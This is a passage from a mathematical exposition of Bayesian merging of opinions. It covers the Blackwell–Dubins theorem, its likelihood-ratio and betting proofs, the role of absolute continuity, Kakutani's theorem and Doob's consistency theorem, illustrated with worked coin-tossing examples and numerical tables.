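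A regular conditional distribution is unique only up to a set of histories with probability zero. On those histories, two people could compute different forecasts from the same measure. This doesn't affect the theorem, because its conclusion already excludes a set of sequences with $Q$-probability zero.

### Who can be sure of agreement?

The theorem assumes absolute continuity in one direction only, and its conclusion holds under only one of the two measures. For example, in an exercise from QuantEcon, a narrow agent has a uniform prior over coin biases between 0 and 1/2, and a broad agent has a uniform prior over biases between 0 and 1. The narrow agent's probability for any event is at most twice the broad agent's, so the narrow agent's measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the broad agent's. The reverse fails because the event "the long-run frequency of heads is above 1/2"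 has probability 1/2 for the broad agent and 0 for the narrow one.

The narrow agent's posterior is the broad agent's posterior conditioned on a bias below 1/2. The two posteriors differ most in the probability they assign to a bias below 1/2, so $d_n$ equals the broad agent's posterior probability that the bias is above 1/2. This probability starts at 0.5, and after ten tosses it is 0.27 with four heads and 0.73 with six. QuantEcon drew forty biases from the broad agent's prior and simulated 3,000 tosses of each coin. The distance ended within 0.004 of 0 for every coin with a bias below 1/2 and within 0.004 of 1 for every coin with a bias above 1/2.

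The narrow agent is therefore certain that the two will come to agree, while the broad agent gives this a probability of 1/2. The theorem implies only the narrow agent's certainty. If the coin has bias 0.7, that certainty is misplaced.

If each measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, the theorem applies in both directions, so both agents are certain that they will agree. The sceptic and the optimist are in this position.

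### The likelihood ratio

The standard proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to the history:

$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x^n)}{P(x^n)}.$$

Let $Q$ be the sceptic's measure and $P$ the optimist's, and let the ratio be the probability of the tosses so far under $Q$ divided by their probability under $P$. The ratio starts at 1. The sceptic assigns probability 1/9 to a head on the first toss and the optimist assigns 8/9, so a head lowers the ratio to 1/8 and a tail raises it to 8. The optimist's expected value for the ratio after one toss is $8/9 \times 1/8 + 1/9 \times 8 = 1$, the same as before the toss.

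The same holds at every later step. The next observation $x$ multiplies the ratio by $Q(x \mid x^n)/P(x \mid x^n)$. Weighting each possible factor by $P(x \mid x^n)$ cancels the denominator, so the factor's expected value under $P$ is the sum of the probabilities $Q(x \mid x^n)$, which is 1. So $Z_n$ is a martingale under $P$.

Absolute continuity guarantees that this martingale has a useful limit. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, there is a non-negative function $Z_\infty$ of the entire infinite sequence such that

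$$Q(A) = \mathbb{E}_P[Z_\infty \mathbf{1}_A] \quad\text{for every event } A,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 if $A$ occurs and 0 otherwise. This function is the density of $Q$ with respect to $P$, and one can think of it as the likelihood ratio for the complete sequence. The current ratio is the conditional expectation of the final one:

$$Z_n = \mathbb{E}_P[Z_\infty \mid x^n].$$

$Z_n$ is the estimate of $Z_\infty$ that an agent with measure $P$ would make after $n$ observations. By Lévy's upward theorem, if a quantity has a finite mean and the whole sequence of observations determines it, successive estimates of it converge to its actual value almost surely. Hence $Z_n \to Z_\infty$ $P$-almost surely.

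An example from Leike shows what can happen without absolute continuity. Let $P$ describe a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3, and $Q$ a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3. Each head halves the ratio and each tail doubles it. Under $P$ the expected ratio stays at 1, since $2/3 \times 1/2 + 1/3 \times 2 = 1$. But heads outnumber tails in the long run, so the ratio goes to 0 $P$-almost surely. The average stays at 1 because increasingly rare histories have increasingly large ratios, and no function $Z_\infty$ can serve as a density.

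For the sceptic and the optimist, the density has a simple formula. It is the ratio of their prior densities at the long-run frequency of heads, $\bar p$:

$$Z_\infty = \frac{8(1-\bar p)^7}{8\bar p^7} = \left(\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}\right)^7.$$

This is 0.0131 at $\bar p = 0.65$. If 65% of the tosses land heads, the ratio $Z_n$ is 0.044 after 20 tosses, 0.018 after 100 and 0.0136 after 1,000.

### The proof

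The proof below follows QuantEcon's version. It writes $d_n$ as a fraction, then shows that the denominator has a positive limit and that the numerator goes to zero.

**A formula for the distance.** By the definition of $Z_\infty$ and Bayes' rule,

$$Q(A \mid x^n) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[Z_\infty \mathbf{1}_A \mid x^n]}{Z_n}.$$

So the forecast $Q(\cdot \mid x^n)$ has density $Z_\infty/Z_n$ with respect to the forecast $P(\cdot \mid x^n)$.

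When one measure has density $f$ with respect to another, their total variation distance is half the average of $|f-1|$ under the second. The measures differ most on the event that $f$ is greater than 1. Since both give total probability 1, the excess there equals the shortfall everywhere else, and the average of $|f-1|$ counts the same disagreement twice. Putting $f = Z_\infty/Z_n$ gives

$$d_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n|\;\big|\;x^n\big]}{2Z_n}.$$

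The distance is thus half the expected error of the estimate $Z_n$, relative to the size of the estimate.

We can check this with Clara and Dev after a single head. The ratio is $1/(3/4) = 4/3$. Dev now gives probability 2/3 to every toss landing heads, in which case the final ratio is 2. Otherwise the final ratio is 0. The expected error is $2/3 \times 2/3 + 1/3 \times 4/3 = 8/9$. Dividing by $2 \times 4/3$ gives 1/3, as before.

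**The denominator** $Z_n$ converges to $Z_\infty$ except on a set of sequences with $P$-probability zero. By absolute continuity, that set also has $Q$-probability zero. The limit must also be positive, so that the denominator eventually stays away from zero. To see that it is positive $Q$-almost surely, let $A$ be the event that $Z_\infty = 0$. By the definition of the density, $Q(A)$ is the average under $P$ of $Z_\infty \mathbf{1}_A$. This product is zero on every sequence, so $Q(A) = 0$.

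Under $P$ the limit can be zero with positive probability. If Dev's coin is fair, it eventually lands tails and the ratio drops to 0. This is why the conclusion is limited to $Q$-almost every sequence.

The numerator averages the error over all the ways in which the history might continue, only one of which is the actual sequence. The convergence of $Z_n$ to $Z_\infty$ is therefore not enough to make this average go to zero. A very unlikely continuation with an enormous $Z_\infty$ could keep it high, even while the error on the actual sequence vanishes. Enormous ratios do occur. If the long-run frequency of heads is 0.1, the ratio between the sceptic and the optimist tends to $9^7$, nearly 4.8 million.

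Averaging over histories as well gives an easier result. Martingale theory shows that $\mathbb{E}_P|Z_\infty - Z_n|$ goes to zero, and the formula for $d_n$ implies that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[d_n] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_P|Z_\infty - Z_n|.$$

The expected distance therefore goes to zero under $Q$, so a large distance at any given late time is improbable. Pomatto and colleagues define merging this way. Blackwell and Dubins proved the stronger result that the distance converges to zero almost surely. This rules out the possibility that large distances become improbable at each late time but still recur forever on every sequence, at longer and longer intervals.

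To prove almost sure convergence, choose a cap $M$ and split the final ratio into a bounded part and an excess:

$$U = \min(Z_\infty, M), \qquad V = \max(Z_\infty - M,\, 0).$$

Write $U_n$ and $V_n$ for the conditional expectations of $U$ and $V$ given the history, so that $Z_n = U_n + V_n$. The error $|Z_\infty - Z_n|$ is at most $|U-U_n| + V + V_n$. Given the history, the expected value of $V$ is $V_n$, so the numerator is at most

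$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|U-U_n|\;\big|\;x^n\big] + 2V_n.$$

The second term tends to $2V$, by Lévy's theorem. For the first term, let $W_m$ be the supremum of the errors $|U-U_k|$ over all $k \ge m$. The first term is then at most $\mathbb{E}_P[W_m \mid x^n]$ for $n \ge m$. Since $W_m$ never exceeds $M$, it has a finite mean, so Lévy's theorem applies again and this bound tends to $W_m$ as $n$ grows. This is true for every $m$, and $W_m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows because $U_k$ converges to $U$, so the first term goes to zero. QuantEcon identifies this step as Hunt's lemma.

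In the limit, then, the numerator is at most $2\max(Z_\infty - M, 0)$ for every whole number $M$. On any one sequence, $Z_\infty$ is finite, so some $M$ exceeds it, and for that $M$ the bound is 0. The numerator therefore goes to zero. Since the denominator has a positive limit, $d_n \to 0$ $Q$-almost surely.

The splitting is unnecessary if the agent with measure $P$ gives $Q$ itself a prior weight $w > 0$, as Dev gives Clara's hypothesis a weight of one half. Then $P(x^n) \ge w\,Q(x^n)$ for every history, so the ratio $Q(x^n)/P(x^n)$ never exceeds $1/w$.

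### A proof with bets

In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996) found the original proof elegant but unintuitive. They gave a proof by contradiction that needs little more than a law of large numbers.

Suppose that, with positive $Q$-probability, the distance does not go to zero. Then there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, with positive $Q$-probability, the agents infinitely often assign probabilities to some future event that differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Miller and Sanchirico show that the event can always be chosen so that a finite number of further observations will decide it. Each time the agents disagree this much, they can make a bet on the event from which both expect to gain.

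For example, suppose the event has probability 0.5 under $P$ and 0.6 under $Q$. The agent with measure $P$ pays the other \$9 if the event occurs and receives \$11 if it doesn't, so that agent expects to gain $0.5 \times 11 - 0.5 \times 9 = 1$ dollar. The other expects to gain $0.6 \times 9 - 0.4 \times 11 = 1$ dollar. In general, one can choose the payments so that each agent expects to win exactly one dollar and no payment exceeds $2/\varepsilon$.

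The agents make each new bet only after the previous one has been settled, so the bets are uncorrelated in the sense that a law of large numbers requires. Each agent is certain that, if the disagreements never end, their own average winnings will tend to one dollar per bet. Under $Q$, there is a positive probability that the disagreements never end and the agent with measure $Q$ wins a dollar per bet on average. This event has probability zero under $P$, so $Q$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $P$.

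This proof makes the role of absolute continuity easier to see, because it turns a persistent disagreement about how probable events are into a disagreement about which events are possible. Unlike the likelihood-ratio proof, it doesn't give a formula for $d_n$.

### The sceptic and the optimist again

These two agents differ only in how they weight the possible biases, so $d_n$ equals the total variation distance between their posteriors over the bias. The sceptic's posterior density divided by the optimist's is $((1-p)/p)^7/Z_n$, which falls as $p$ rises. The two densities therefore cross only once, and the agents disagree most about whether the long-run frequency of heads is above the crossing point.

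Before any tosses, the densities cross at 1/2. The sceptic assigns probability 1/256 to a long-run frequency above 1/2 and the optimist assigns it 255/256, so $d_0 = 254/256 \approx 0.99$. After 65 heads in 100 tosses, the densities cross at about 0.639 and $d_{100}$ is 0.52.

This also shows how fast the distance falls. For a coin of bias 0.65, both posteriors are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/n}$, and their means are $7/(n+9)$ apart. The gap between the means shrinks like $1/n$ but the width only shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The distance depends on the gap relative to the width, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$:

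$$d_n \approx \frac{7}{\sqrt{2\pi \times 0.65 \times 0.35 \times n}} \approx \frac{5.85}{\sqrt n}.$$

QuantEcon checked this by computing the exact mean of $d_n$ over all possible numbers of heads.

| Tosses | Exact mean distance, bias 0.65 | $5.85/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.519 | 0.585 |
| 500 | 0.255 | 0.262 |
| 1,000 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| 10,000 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

At this rate, the distance falls to 0.01 after about 340,000 tosses, whereas the agents' forecasts of the next toss are within 0.01 of each other after about 700.

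Both posteriors could concentrate on 0.65 without the total variation distance between them going to zero, if their means stayed a fixed number of standard deviations apart.

### A coin outside the theorem

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to a coin of bias exactly 0.65, so these figures don't illustrate it. The theorem's conclusion can fail on a set of sequences with $Q$-probability zero, and both agents assign probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65.

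The sceptic's measure is an average over biases, so if merging has probability one under that measure, it has probability one for every bias outside some set of prior probability zero. The theorem doesn't identify this set, so it leaves open whether the agents merge when the bias is 0.65. They do, as the normal approximation suggests, but the proof uses a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

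Simulating a case the theorem does cover requires drawing the coin's bias from an agent's own prior. QuantEcon did this for 80 sequences, each time drawing a bias from the sceptic's Beta(1, 8) prior and then tossing a coin with that bias repeatedly.

| Tosses | Mean distance | Sequences with distance below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.489 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 0.299 | 68% |

The distance falls much more slowly here than for the coin of bias 0.65. The five slowest sequences all had biases below 0.004. The sceptic expects biases near zero, but the optimist's prior density there, $8p^7$, is tiny, so the optimist needs a lot of evidence to move its posterior that far. After 500 tails in a row, the sceptic's forecast of heads is 0.002 and the optimist's is 0.016. These forecasts differ by only 0.014, but $d_{500}$ is still about 0.94, because the agents assign very different probabilities to heads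 making up more than 0.7% of the tosses in the long run.

The distance averaged over the sceptic's prior is eventually about $14.7/\sqrt n$, two and a half times the figure for the coin of bias 0.65. This approximation becomes accurate slowly. The exact mean is 70% of the approximate value at 500 tosses and 92% at 10,000.

### No rate, and no steady decline

The $1/\sqrt n$ rate is specific to this example. The theorem implies no rate, and an example from Hutter shows that no general rate is possible. In it, an agent gives probability 1/2 to an endless sequence of ones and 1/2 to a sequence of $n$ ones followed by zeros forever, and the second is the truth. Until the first zero appears, the data fit both hypotheses equally well, so the distance between the agent's forecast of the whole future and the truth stays at 1/2. Then it drops to 0. Since $n$ can be any number, no bound such as "below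 0.1 after a thousand observations" holds in general, even for an agent that gives the truth a prior probability of 1/2.

For forecasts over a short horizon, the prior weight of the truth limits the number of mistakes. Suppose every candidate is a single fixed sequence and the agent predicts the next observation that has the most weight. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so if the truth has prior weight $w$, the agent can make at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes. With $w = 0.01$, it can make at most six, though they may come at any time. For forecasts $h$ steps ahead, Hutter multiplies the bound by $h$. For forecasts of the infinite future, the number of mistakes is still finite, but it cannot be bounded in terms of $w$.

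The distance can also rise along the way. Between the narrow agent and the broad one, it rises with every head. For example, it goes from 0.27 after four heads in ten tosses to 0.39 if the next toss is a head. This happens even if the coin's bias is below 1/2 and the agents will eventually agree.

The distance need not fall with each observation, even on average, as a small example will show. For the sceptic and the optimist, it does fall on average for at least the first 400 tosses. QuantEcon computed the expected change at every possible combination of heads and tails over those tosses, and it was always negative under either agent's probabilities.

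Consider a random number from 1 to 5. The measure $P$ is uniform, while $Q$ gives the numbers probabilities 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 0.2. A first observation reveals only whether the number is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4, 5}.

- If it is 1 or 2, $P$ gives each number probability 1/2, while $Q$ gives all the probability to 2. The distance is 1/2.
- If it is 3, 4 or 5, $P$ gives each number 1/3, while $Q$ gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The distance is 1/6.

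The first case has $Q$-probability 0.2 and the second 0.8, so the expected distance under $Q$ is $0.2 \times 1/2 + 0.8 \times 1/6 = 0.233$. Under $P$ it is 0.300. Both agents therefore expect the first observation to increase the distance between their beliefs. A second observation reveals the number, and the distance falls to 0.

The likelihood ratio explains the rise. Its final values for the five numbers are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The initial estimate is 1, which is right for three of them. After the first observation the estimate becomes 1/2 or 4/3, which is wrong for all five. The average *squared* error still falls, from 0.4 to 0.233, because new information never increases the expected squared error of a conditional expectation. But $d_n$ depends on the average absolute error, which can increase.

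## How much must two agents agree on at the start?

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes only that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, which means that the agent with measure $P$ gives positive probability to every event that the other agent considers possible. This condition is usually mild for events that a finite number of observations can decide, but it is much more demanding for events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. Strong merging is essentially impossible without it.

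### Merging requires absolute continuity

Kalai and Lehrer (1992) extended Blackwell and Dubins's work to several kinds of merging. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, credits the 1994 journal version of their paper with the converse of the theorem. If $P$ gives every finite history positive probability and $d_n \to 0$ $Q$-almost surely, then $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$.

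To prove this, suppose absolute continuity fails. Then some event $E$ has probability zero under $P$ and positive probability under $Q$. Conditioning on a history of positive probability leaves a zero probability at zero, so $P(E \mid x^n) = 0$ at every $n$, and $d_n$ is at least $Q(E \mid x^n)$. By Lévy's upward theorem, $Q(E \mid x^n)$ tends to 1 on $Q$-almost every sequence in $E$. The distance therefore tends to 1 on those sequences, which have positive probability under $Q$.

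The narrow and broad agents from the previous section are an example of this. Let $P$ be the narrow agent, whose prior puts no weight on biases above 1/2, let $Q$ be the broad agent, and let $E$ be the event that the long-run frequency of heads exceeds 1/2. The distance $d_n$ is the broad agent's current probability for $E$, which tends to 1 if the coin's bias is above 1/2 and to 0 if it is below. After a hundred tosses, $d_n$ is above 0.9999 if seventy were heads and below 0.0001 if thirty were. If the bias is 0.7, even the agents' forecasts for the next toss stay apart. The broad agent's probability of heads approaches 0.7, while the narrow agent's approaches 1/2 because its posterior concentrates just below that value.

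The narrow agent could avoid this by spreading 1% of its prior uniformly over all biases from 0 to 1 and keeping the other 99% below 1/2. Each measure would then be absolutely continuous with respect to the other, and after seventy heads in a hundred tosses the distance would be below 0.01. The probability the agent gives to high biases affects how fast it comes to agree, but it will eventually agree as long as that probability isn't zero.

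The condition that $P$ gives every finite history positive probability matters because Bayes' rule doesn't determine a forecast after a history of probability zero. Clara is certain that the coin has two heads. If it lands tails, she could adopt any forecast, including the forecast of a fair coin. She would then agree with Dev, who had considered a fair coin possible, even though his measure is not absolutely continuous with respect to hers.

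The theorem also requires countable additivity, which means the probability that one of countably many non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms don't require it. Pomatto and colleagues prove that without countable additivity, absolute continuity, suitably defined, is still necessary but no longer sufficient. In a simplified version of their example, an agent gives probability 1/2 to a coin that is fair forever. It gives the other 1/2 to a coin that is fair until some date and lands heads ever after, but it gives each particular date probability zero. No finite history is evidence for one hypothesis over the other, because the agent is always certain that any change still lies ahead. Even after a million tosses of a coin that is in fact fair forever, the agent will still give probability 1/2 to an eventual endless run of heads.

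### Bets that both agents want to make

The betting proof in the previous section turns a persistent disagreement into an endless series of bets, each of which both agents expect to win. Miller and Sanchirico use the proof to argue that absolute continuity is a much stronger assumption than it looks.

In the simplest example, two agents are both certain that the tosses of a coin are independent. One is certain that the probability of heads is 1/2, and the other that it is slightly higher. Neither agent ever changes its forecast, however much data it sees, so the two can bet against each other on every toss.

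Absolute continuity rules out such situations because any quantity that converges to a fixed value with probability one under $P$ must converge to the same value with probability one under $Q$. This applies to the frequency of heads, the frequency of heads after three tails in a row and the average winnings of every betting scheme. The sceptic and the optimist satisfy the requirement because neither is certain what the frequency will be.

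Miller and Sanchirico conclude that, without some independent reason to expect absolute continuity, assuming it amounts to assuming convergence. The converse theorem supports this conclusion, since it makes the two nearly equivalent. But the equivalence can still be useful, because absolute continuity is sometimes easier to check than convergence. For two priors over a coin's bias, absolute continuity holds if both densities are positive everywhere between 0 and 1, which one can check before the first toss. Miller and Sanchirico accept that the assumption is reasonable for independent observations with a finite number of unknown parameters.

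Agents whose beliefs have less structure may not come to agree. An agent can be described completely by a list of its forecasts of the next observation after each possible history. If two agents filled in their lists at random, we would have no reason to expect their forecasts to be more alike after long histories than after short ones. Bayes' rule wouldn't help, because it only translates between such a list and a probability measure on whole sequences. A follow-up paper, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, argues that typical pairs of agents don't even come to agree about the next observation.

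### Agreement at every finite stage

A weaker condition, *local* absolute continuity, is that the agents agree about which finite histories are possible. For every $n$, if an event depends only on the first $n$ observations and has probability zero under $P$, it also has probability zero under $Q$. Any two agents who give every finite history positive probability satisfy this condition.

Agreeing on which finite histories are possible isn't enough for merging. An agent who is certain that a coin is fair gives every history of $n$ tosses the same probability, $2^{-n}$, so it seems as open-minded as possible about any fixed number of tosses. But it is also certain that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 1/2. Miller and Sanchirico describe the uniform measure as open-minded in the finite case and highly opinionated in the infinite one.

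A second agent who is certain that the bias is 0.51 gives this event probability zero. No finite history changes either probability, so $d_n$ is 1 at every $n$. The same is true of any two mutually singular measures that give every finite history positive probability.

If $Q$ is locally absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, the likelihood ratio $Z_n = Q(x^n)/P(x^n)$ is $Q$-almost surely finite at each $n$. Absolute continuity also requires the limit of $Z_n$ to be $Q$-almost surely finite. For example, if $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ is a coin with bias 0.51, the ratio is finite after every toss but grows without bound when $Q$ is true.

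### Kakutani's theorem

If both agents regard the observations as independent, how quickly their forecasts must approach each other for the ratio to have a finite limit is known exactly. Each agent's forecast for each observation is then fixed in advance, so neither learns from the data. The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani found this result in 1948, and QuantEcon applies it to merging.

Let $f_m$ and $g_m$ be the densities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the $m$-th observation, and suppose that the two agents agree at each step about which events have probability zero. The overlap between the two forecasts is

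$$\rho_m = \int \sqrt{f_m g_m},$$

which is the integral in the Hellinger distance. It equals 1 if the forecasts are identical, and the overlaps at successive steps multiply.

> **Theorem (Kakutani, 1948).** If the infinite product $\rho_1\rho_2\rho_3\cdots$ is positive, each measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. If it is zero, the measures are mutually singular.

The product is positive exactly when the sum of the shortfalls $1-\rho_m$ is finite.

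The proof uses $\sqrt{Z_n}$. The $m$-th observation multiplies it by $\sqrt{g_m/f_m}$, whose expected value under $P$ is $\rho_m$, so the expected value of $\sqrt{Z_n}$ is $\rho_1\cdots\rho_n$.

If the infinite product is zero, this expected value goes to zero, and $Z_n$ tends to 0 $P$-almost surely. The same argument with the agents swapped shows that $Z_n$ tends to infinity $Q$-almost surely. The event "$Z_n$ tends to 0" therefore has probability one under $P$ and zero under $Q$.

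If the product is positive, then for times $n < N$ the expected squared difference between $\sqrt{Z_n}$ and $\sqrt{Z_N}$ under $P$ is $2(1-\rho_{n+1}\cdots\rho_N)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. The ratio $Z_n$ therefore converges to a limit whose expected value under $P$ is still 1, and this limit is the density of $Q$ with respect to $P$. Swapping the agents shows that $P$ also has a density with respect to $Q$.

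Since the past carries no information about the future here, $d_n$ doesn't depend on the history. It either falls to 0 along a fixed schedule or equals 1 at every $n$.

QuantEcon's main example has normal observations with standard deviation 1. The first agent believes that each has mean 0, and the second believes that the $m$-th has mean $\mu_m$. The overlap is $\exp(-\mu_m^2/8)$, so the agents merge exactly when the sum of the squares $\mu_m^2$ is finite. There is also a formula for the distance:

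$$d_n = 2\Phi(\sigma_n/2) - 1, \qquad \sigma_n^2 = \sum_{m>n}\mu_m^2.$$

The formula is simple because the likelihood ratio for future observations depends only on their weighted sum, $\sum \mu_m x_m$. Both agents think this sum is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, but they disagree about its mean by $\sigma_n$ standard deviations. If $\sigma_n$ is infinite, $d_n = 1$.

If $\mu_m = c/m$, the sum of squares is finite, and $d_n$ falls roughly as $c/\sqrt{2\pi n}$. If $\mu_m = c/\sqrt m$, the sum of squares is $c^2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots)$, which is infinite. The figures below are for $c = 2$.

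| Observations seen | Means $2/m$: next observation | Means $2/m$: entire future | Means $2/\sqrt m$: next observation | Means $2/\sqrt m$: entire future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |

In both cases the forecasts of the next observation converge. With means $2/\sqrt m$, however, the agents continue to disagree about longer and longer sequences of future observations. After 1,000 observations, the probabilities they give to any event about the next one differ by at most 0.025. But there is an event about the weighted sum of the next 1,718 observations to which the first agent gives probability 0.16 and the second gives 0.84. After a million observations, a disagreement this large takes about 1.7 million more to settle. There are therefore always bets that both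 agents want to make, but these take longer and longer to settle. Their disagreement about any fixed number of coming observations does vanish, which Kalai and Lehrer call weak merging.

### Does the agent's measure cover the truth?

Let $Q$ be the process that generates the data and $P$ an agent's belief. The same condition determines whether the agent's forecasts of the whole future approach the true probabilities. The usual way to satisfy it is to give the exact true environment a positive prior probability $w$, called a grain of truth. Then $P(A) \ge w\,Q(A)$ for every event $A$.

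*On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* points out that this inequality is stronger than absolute continuity. For example, the sceptic's measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the optimist's, but no $w$ satisfies the inequality, because the ratio of the sceptic's probability to the optimist's is unbounded as the frequency of heads approaches zero.

The stronger condition bounds the agent's total error. Since the agent gives every history at least $w$ times its true probability, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the agent is at most $\log(1/w)$, however many observations there are. For $w = 0.01$, the bound is 4.6. By Pinsker's inequality, the agent's next-step forecast is then off by more than 0.1 at most 230 times on average.

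Hutter proved that if the true environment is on an agent's countable list of candidates, the agent doesn't need to average over them for its forecasts to merge with the truth. It can always use the single candidate that gives the shortest combined description of the candidate and the data.

There are uncountably many possible biases, so no countable list of coins includes them all. A continuous prior covers every bias, but its forecasts of the whole future stay at distance 1 from the truth, like the sceptic's.

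Ryabko shows that no forecaster can merge with coins of every bias. To merge with a coin of bias $p$, a forecaster must give positive probability to the event that the long-run frequency is exactly $p$. The events for different biases don't overlap, so at most ten of them can have probability 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have probability 0.01 or more, and so on. Only countably many can therefore have positive probability, so a forecaster can merge with only countably many of the coins. For example, an agent with a point mass on every fraction between 0 and 1 merges with a coin of bias 2/3 but stays at distance 1 from a coin of bias $1/\sqrt 2$, even though its next-toss forecasts approach the true probability for both.

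Ryabko's main result for total variation is that if some forecaster merges with every environment in a class, however large the class, then so does a Bayesian mixture of countably many of its members. The mixture's weights can be any positive numbers that add up to 1.

The proof chooses the mixture's environments one at a time. Since $R$ merges with each environment in the class, each has a density with respect to $R$ and covers the sequences where that density is positive. The first environment chosen covers a set with nearly the largest possible probability under $R$, and each later one adds nearly as much probability as possible to what is already covered. The additions don't overlap, so their probabilities must shrink to zero. No environment in the class can then have positive probability outside the part that the chosen ones cover, because it would have been a better choice at some step.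 Any event with positive probability under an environment in the class therefore has positive probability under at least one chosen environment, and so under the mixture.

The class can be uncountable. For example, the predictive measures of all agents with Beta priors are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so any one of them merges with all the rest.

Ryabko thinks the theorem justifies the Bayesian approach to prediction, since a Bayesian forecaster succeeds whenever any forecaster does. But the mixture depends on the class, and the theorem gives no way to choose the class. Miller and Sanchirico's objection to countable lists also applies here. The possible environments are uncountable, so even an open-minded agent must leave some off the list, and an agent whose list contains the truth must have known a great deal before the first observation. They find the assumption that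 the list contains the truth even less plausible in repeated games, where the players' own strategies produce the observations.

One response is to choose a very large list, such as all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate. This family is countable, and Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over it in work published in 1978. It includes the coin of bias $1/\sqrt 2$ but excludes almost all biases, since only countably many numbers are computable.

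### From pairs to communities

Suppose a community of agents watches the same data, and their measures are all absolutely continuous with respect to each other. Any two members will come to agree. But if the community is infinite, the widest disagreement between members at each time may not shrink to zero.

Schervish and Seidenfeld (1990), in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, applied the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to compact sets of distributions, in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. They found that the degree of consensus depends on the kind of convergence used to define compactness.

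The easiest case is a community where every member's measure is a weighted average of the same finite set of measures. After any history, each member's forecast is still an average of the set's forecasts, with updated weights. No two members' forecasts can be further apart than the two most distant forecasts in the set, so the whole community merges together.

Suppose that the community is compact in total variation distance. Then every member is close to one of finitely many representatives, whose opinions merge. For large enough $n$, any two members chosen in advance will very probably have close opinions after $n$ observations.

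Even so, there may always be someone who disagrees. For example, suppose a community consists of an agent who is certain that a coin is fair and one dissenter for each finite history. Each dissenter shares the first agent's beliefs, except that after its own history it forecasts heads on the next toss with probability 0.9. Dissenters with long histories are very close to the first agent in total variation, because their histories are improbable, and this makes the community compact. Yet after every history one dissenter forecasts 0.9 and everyone else forecasts 0.5, and nobody can tell in advance which dissenter it will be.

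Compactness in the Prokhorov distance guarantees even less. Suppose each date has its own dissenter, who forecasts heads with probability 0.9 on that date's toss whatever has happened before, and otherwise agrees with the first agent. As the dates get later, the dissenters approach the first agent in Prokhorov distance, which gives little weight to distant tosses, but each is 0.4 away in total variation. Any two members of the set agree completely once both their dates have passed, but for every future date there is a member who will disagree with all the others about that date's toss.

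## When does an agent's belief settle on the true parameter?

The sceptic's forecasts of the whole future never match those of a coin of bias exactly 0.65, but its posterior does concentrate around 0.65. A posterior is *consistent* at a parameter value if, when that value is the true one, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of it tends to 1 almost surely. This can happen even if the prior gave the exact true value probability zero. For coins, consistency requires only weak conditions on the prior, but when the parameter has infinitely many dimensions, an agent whose prior appears to rule nothing out can become nearly certain of something false.

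Assume throughout that the true environment is among the candidates, and that the observations are independent draws from a distribution $P_\theta$.

### Doob's theorem

> **Theorem (Doob, 1949).** Suppose that different parameter values give different distributions of observations. Then, for any prior $\pi$, the posterior is consistent at every parameter value outside a set of $\pi$-probability zero.

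(The parameters and observations must also lie in reasonably well-behaved spaces, and $P_\theta(A)$ must depend measurably on $\theta$.)

In the proof, $\theta$ is drawn from the agent's prior and the observations are then drawn from $P_\theta$. The agent's probability that $\theta$ lies in a region $B$ is a bounded martingale, so by Lévy's upward theorem it converges to the probability of $B$ given the infinite sequence of observations.

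The complete sequence determines the parameter. By the law of large numbers, its long-run frequencies give $P_\theta(A)$ for each event $A$ in a countable collection. These probabilities determine $P_\theta$, which determines $\theta$. The limit is therefore 1 if $\theta$ is in $B$ and 0 if it isn't. This holds for countably many regions at once. For a coin, the intervals with rational endpoints are enough, because every neighbourhood of a bias contains such an interval around that bias.

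So the posterior concentrates on the true parameter with probability one when $\theta$ is drawn from the prior. This probability is the average, over the prior, of the probability of success under each $P_\theta$. Since none of these probabilities exceeds 1, their average can equal 1 only if they equal 1 for almost every $\theta$ under the prior. Most of the work in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* is proving that the rule for recovering the parameter from the sequence is measurable, a step this outline skips.

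Doob's theorem implies that every agent is certain it will find the truth. The online notebook *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) remarks that this is less reassuring than one might wish. An agent certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 satisfies the theorem, but its posterior is consistent only at 0.30. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* replies that such examples show only that the theorem is of little use when the prior is badly chosen. If there are finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the set of parameter values where consistency fails has volume zero. The same paper concedes that the theorem can't settle whether any particular value is in that set.

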